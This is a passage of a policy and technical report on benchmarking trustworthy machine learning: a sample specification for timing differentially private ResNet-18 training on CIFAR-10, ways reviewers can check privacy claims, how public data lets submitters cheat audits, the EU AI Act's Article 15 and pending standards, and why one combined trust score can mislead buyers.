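The specification below is an example of protected time to train. The right-hand column lists the details Kandakatla published for the CIFAR-10 task at ε = 8.

| Item | Proposed rule | Kandakatla's published details |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test photos; no other data or pretrained weights | CIFAR-10 |
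| Model | ResNet-18 without batch normalisation | ResNet-18, 11.2 million parameters |
| Unit of privacy | One training photo and all altered copies of it; neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one photo | Clipping and noise for each example |
| Guarantee | ε of at most 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵, from one named version of an accounting program | ε = 8, δ = 10⁻⁵, Rényi accounting |
| Clipping | Norm of 1 for the whole gradient | Norm of 1 |
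| Accuracy target | 56% on the test photos | 56.4% on average |
| Sampling | Poisson sampling with a secure random generator; padding allowed | Poisson sampling with a secure random generator |
| Audit | Direct tests of the privacy code and one extra run with planted canaries | None |
| Runs | Ten private and ten ordinary, with different random seeds | Three |
| Reported figures | Every run's time, energy, accuracy, steps and final ε, along with the audit result | 3.55 times the ordinary training time for 120 epochs |

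Batch normalisation, a standard part of ResNets, adjusts each photo's values using averages over the whole batch. One photo can therefore affect the gradients of all the others, so clipping each gradient no longer limits that photo's influence. Sharma and colleagues kept batch normalisation in their private ResNet but turned off its stored averages, which doesn't stop the photos in a batch from affecting each other during training. Reviewers would need to look for this kind of error.

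The δ of 10⁻⁵ is also a weak point. It should be well below one divided by the number of photos, but it is only half of that. A stricter benchmark could use 10⁻⁶, which would reduce accuracy slightly.

Kandakatla's results don't include the training time in minutes or the point at which the model first reached 56%. They show only that its average accuracy was above that target after 120 epochs, so reaching 56% probably took no more than 3.55 times as long as a full ordinary run, or 213 minutes if the ordinary run took an hour. The average exceeded the target by only 0.4 points, so one or two of the three runs may have missed it, and the benchmark would need a rule for counting runs that miss.

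With a target of 86%, the same private model would have no result at all, although the ordinary model would pass with 86.7%. The choice of target therefore decides whether the benchmark reports a modest slowdown or a complete failure. It also decides which training recipes look usable, as the accuracy figures from De and colleagues show:

| Accuracy target | Kandakatla's private models that reach it | De and colleagues' private models that reach it |
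|---|---|---|
| 45% | ε = 2, 4 and 8 | ε = 2, 4 and 8 |
| 50% | ε = 4 and 8 | ε = 2, 4 and 8 |
| 56% | ε = 8 | ε = 2, 4 and 8 |
| 70% | None | ε = 4 and 8 |
| 80% | None | ε = 8 |
| 86% | None | None |

A 56% target at ε = 8 is too easy for a good recipe, because De and colleagues reached 56.4% at ε = 1. It would reward fast training of a model too inaccurate to be useful. MLPerf usually sets targets close to the best known results, which here would be about 80% at ε = 8. Kandakatla's recipe would miss that target, but a benchmark reference should be better than a default setup. Submitters could also report when each run passed 56% and 70%, which would take almost no extra work and give readers several points on the curve that Kandakatla suggests mapping.

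The times at the lower targets would need careful reading because they would depend on the target each run was planned for. A developer chooses DP-SGD's noise for a planned number of steps, and more steps require more noise at each step for the same ε. A run planned for 80% would therefore reach 56% later than a run planned for 56%, though it would have used only part of its ε by then.

If the standard deviation is 5%, ten runs per machine could detect a difference of about 7% between two machines' average times. Ten ordinary runs, ten private runs and one audit run would take about as long as 49 ordinary runs. At one hour per ordinary run and Kandakatla's cloud price of $2.48 an hour, they would cost about $120. For a task this small, computing would cost far less than the engineers' time.

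### Who would check the results

MLPerf's submitters already review each other's code and logs, and competitors have a strong reason to look for mistakes. Private training would give them more to check, but several tests are simple:

- Give the clipping code an example with an enormous gradient and confirm that the total changes by no more than the clipping norm.
- Run one step with all gradients set to zero and measure the noise. ResNet-18 produces 11.2 million noise values per step, enough to estimate their spread to within a small fraction of 1%.
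- Look at the logged batch sizes. Poisson sampling makes them vary, so a log with exactly 500 real photos in every batch means that the submitter didn't use it.
- Compare the model's learning speed with the reference. MLPerf already does this to catch unfair advantages, and it could also catch missing noise, which usually makes a model learn faster.

At ε = 8, these tests would be more useful than a one-run audit with 1,000 canaries, which couldn't contradict the claim even if the software had added no noise. At ε = 2, the audit would contradict the claim with 24 correct guesses out of 24. An audit that uses the noisy gradients from every step would be stronger, and submitters have little reason to withhold them when the training data is public.

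Public data also makes audits easier to cheat. Suppose MLCommons gave each submitter a copy of CIFAR-10 with 1,000 photos secretly removed, then tested whether an attacker could tell those photos from 1,000 left in. A dishonest submitter could compare its copy with the public one, find the missing photos and train on them as well. The attacker could no longer tell the two groups apart, so a leaky model would look private. If MLCommons planted canaries instead, a submitter could recognise them as additions and delete them.

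An independent laboratory could avoid this by running the submitter's code itself. Participants at the NIST workshop discussed letting outside organisations do "glass-box" testing, in which the tester can examine the system's inner workings. MLPerf submitters already share their code, so they would have less to lose than companies that keep theirs secret. A laboratory couldn't rerun every large job, but it could check a few steps on a smaller machine.

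In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 studies of weaknesses in AI benchmarks. One study they cite looked at 24 leading language model benchmarks and found that only four provided scripts for repeating the results. At most ten reported several runs or the statistical significance of their results.

### Whether the tests should stay secret

Attack software for image classifiers can be public, because the attack computes new changes for each model. The test images are a greater worry, since a submitter could train on them. For chat models, the requests have to stay secret while they are in use. Eriksson and colleagues give an example from 2023 in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems published before September 5, 2021, but couldn't solve any published later. It had apparently memorised the older answers.

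For the FERET face recognition evaluation, according to NIST, the organisers gave researchers one part of the data for developing algorithms and kept the other for supervised tests. MLCommons could split its requests the same way in each round and publish the hidden ones once the results were final. Everyone could then check the scores, but MLCommons would have to write new requests for the next round. It could also reuse a small, unpublished set in every round to detect whether the new requests were harder or easier than the old ones.

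### Who would pay

MLPerf's submitters, most of which sell hardware, pay for their own tests. A company whose chips handle private training well would gladly fund a benchmark that showed it. Its competitors, which also help write the rules, would prefer to keep the current ones. Eriksson and colleagues describe a similar conflict across AI research, where commercial competition discourages companies from looking hard for weaknesses in their own products.

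Governments could pay for the parts of a benchmark that no company wants to fund. Participants at the NIST workshop suggested that the US government could help build test datasets and provide shared computing. They pointed to TREC, a long-running series of text-search tests, as a case where modest public spending had supported a much larger amount of research. Shadow models, hidden prompts and independent laboratories would suit public funding because every submitter could use them.

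Buyers could also give vendors a commercial reason to take part. If hospitals asked for private training times whenever they bought servers, vendors would measure those times. Regulation could encourage buyers to ask.

### What the EU AI Act may require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including some used in medicine, hiring and policing. Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against data poisoning, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks, among others. The last category presumably includes membership inference and the extraction of training data.

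Article 15 also requires the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks" for accuracy and robustness. Recital 74 connects this to the EU's laws on measuring instruments, which aim to make commercial measurements accurate and fair. But Article 15 sets no minimum robust accuracy and no maximum ε. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that developers tested their system against, but Article 15 doesn't specify which tests to run.

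The EU AI Act's clause on benchmarks may not cover adversarial robustness. The article that contains it discusses robustness mainly as resistance to errors and faults, and lists adversarial examples under cybersecurity. The clause names accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", which may or may not include resistance to attack. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines how the law's terms differ from those used in machine learning research, partly to help the people who will design the benchmarks.

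These rules don't apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm article, reports that amendments postponing them took effect on July 27, 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, most high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027 to comply. Those built into regulated products, probably including a scan-reading model sold as part of a medical device, have until August 2, 2028.

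Harmonised standards will set the detailed requirements. A developer that follows one of these standards can presume that its system complies with the matching part of the law, but it can't presume this from a benchmark score. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only the standard on quality management.

prEN 18282, on cybersecurity, is the standard most closely related to adversarial robustness and leakage. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists it as still in development. Under its draft scope, the standard would cover adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks and provide objective criteria for judging technical solutions, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists May 7, 2026, as the start of public comment on the draft. Comments on a separate draft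 about accuracy and robustness closed in January 2026, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia.

Demand for a shared test could grow quickly if the final cybersecurity standard requires results from particular attacks, but the effect may be small if the standard accepts a written description of the developer's security measures. Either way, Article 15 supports some designs more than others. A developer that quantizes its model after testing it must ensure that the model still performs consistently, and a preservation check would provide evidence of that. A profile could go into the instructions for use and the technical documents that regulators read. Article 15 does not require a developer to know how fast a machine trains a private model, so it would create demand for timed private training only if many developers chose DP-SGD to comply.

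### Whether one trust score would mislead buyers

A single score would be easier to advertise and to write into a purchase contract than a table of ten figures. But someone has to choose the weights, and the weights can decide the winner. Suppose two systems have these scores out of 100:

| | Speed | Privacy | Robustness | Equal weights | Half the weight on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 30 | 60 | 60.0 | 67.5 |
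| System B | 60 | 70 | 56 | 62.0 | 61.5 |

System B wins with equal weights, and system A wins if speed counts for half. A system can also fail completely on one measure and still get a high average. One that scored 100 for speed, 95 for privacy and 0 for robustness would average 65 with equal weights, more than either A or B, although an attacker could fool it every time.

Separate scores can mislead too, if they don't measure what buyers think they do. Eriksson and colleagues describe a model that appeared to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. It had learned to recognise the chest drains that doctors use to treat the condition, and its performance fell by more than 20% when images showing drains were excluded. They also cite evidence that scores on many safety benchmarks closely follow a model's general ability, so a company could present a more capable model as a safer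 one.

Eriksson and colleagues work at the European Commission's research centre, so the Commission's own staff have clearly warned about relying on benchmarks, which Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage. They worry most that a number can create false certainty about something nobody has properly defined. A label reading "private, ε = 8" would invite this mistake. It would be true of the training photos in the sample specification, but a hospital might think it also covered patients' messages to a chatbot, which DP-SGD does not protect.

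Some buyers will still need a yes-or-no answer. They could get one by setting minimum requirements for each property, so that high speed couldn't make up for poor privacy. A hospital might accept only systems with ε of at most 3 per patient, at least 50% robust accuracy under a named attack, and separate caches for each customer, then choose the fastest. The hospital would set those limits based on how much a leak or a wrong diagnosis would harm its patients, and another buyer could apply different limits to the same published figures.
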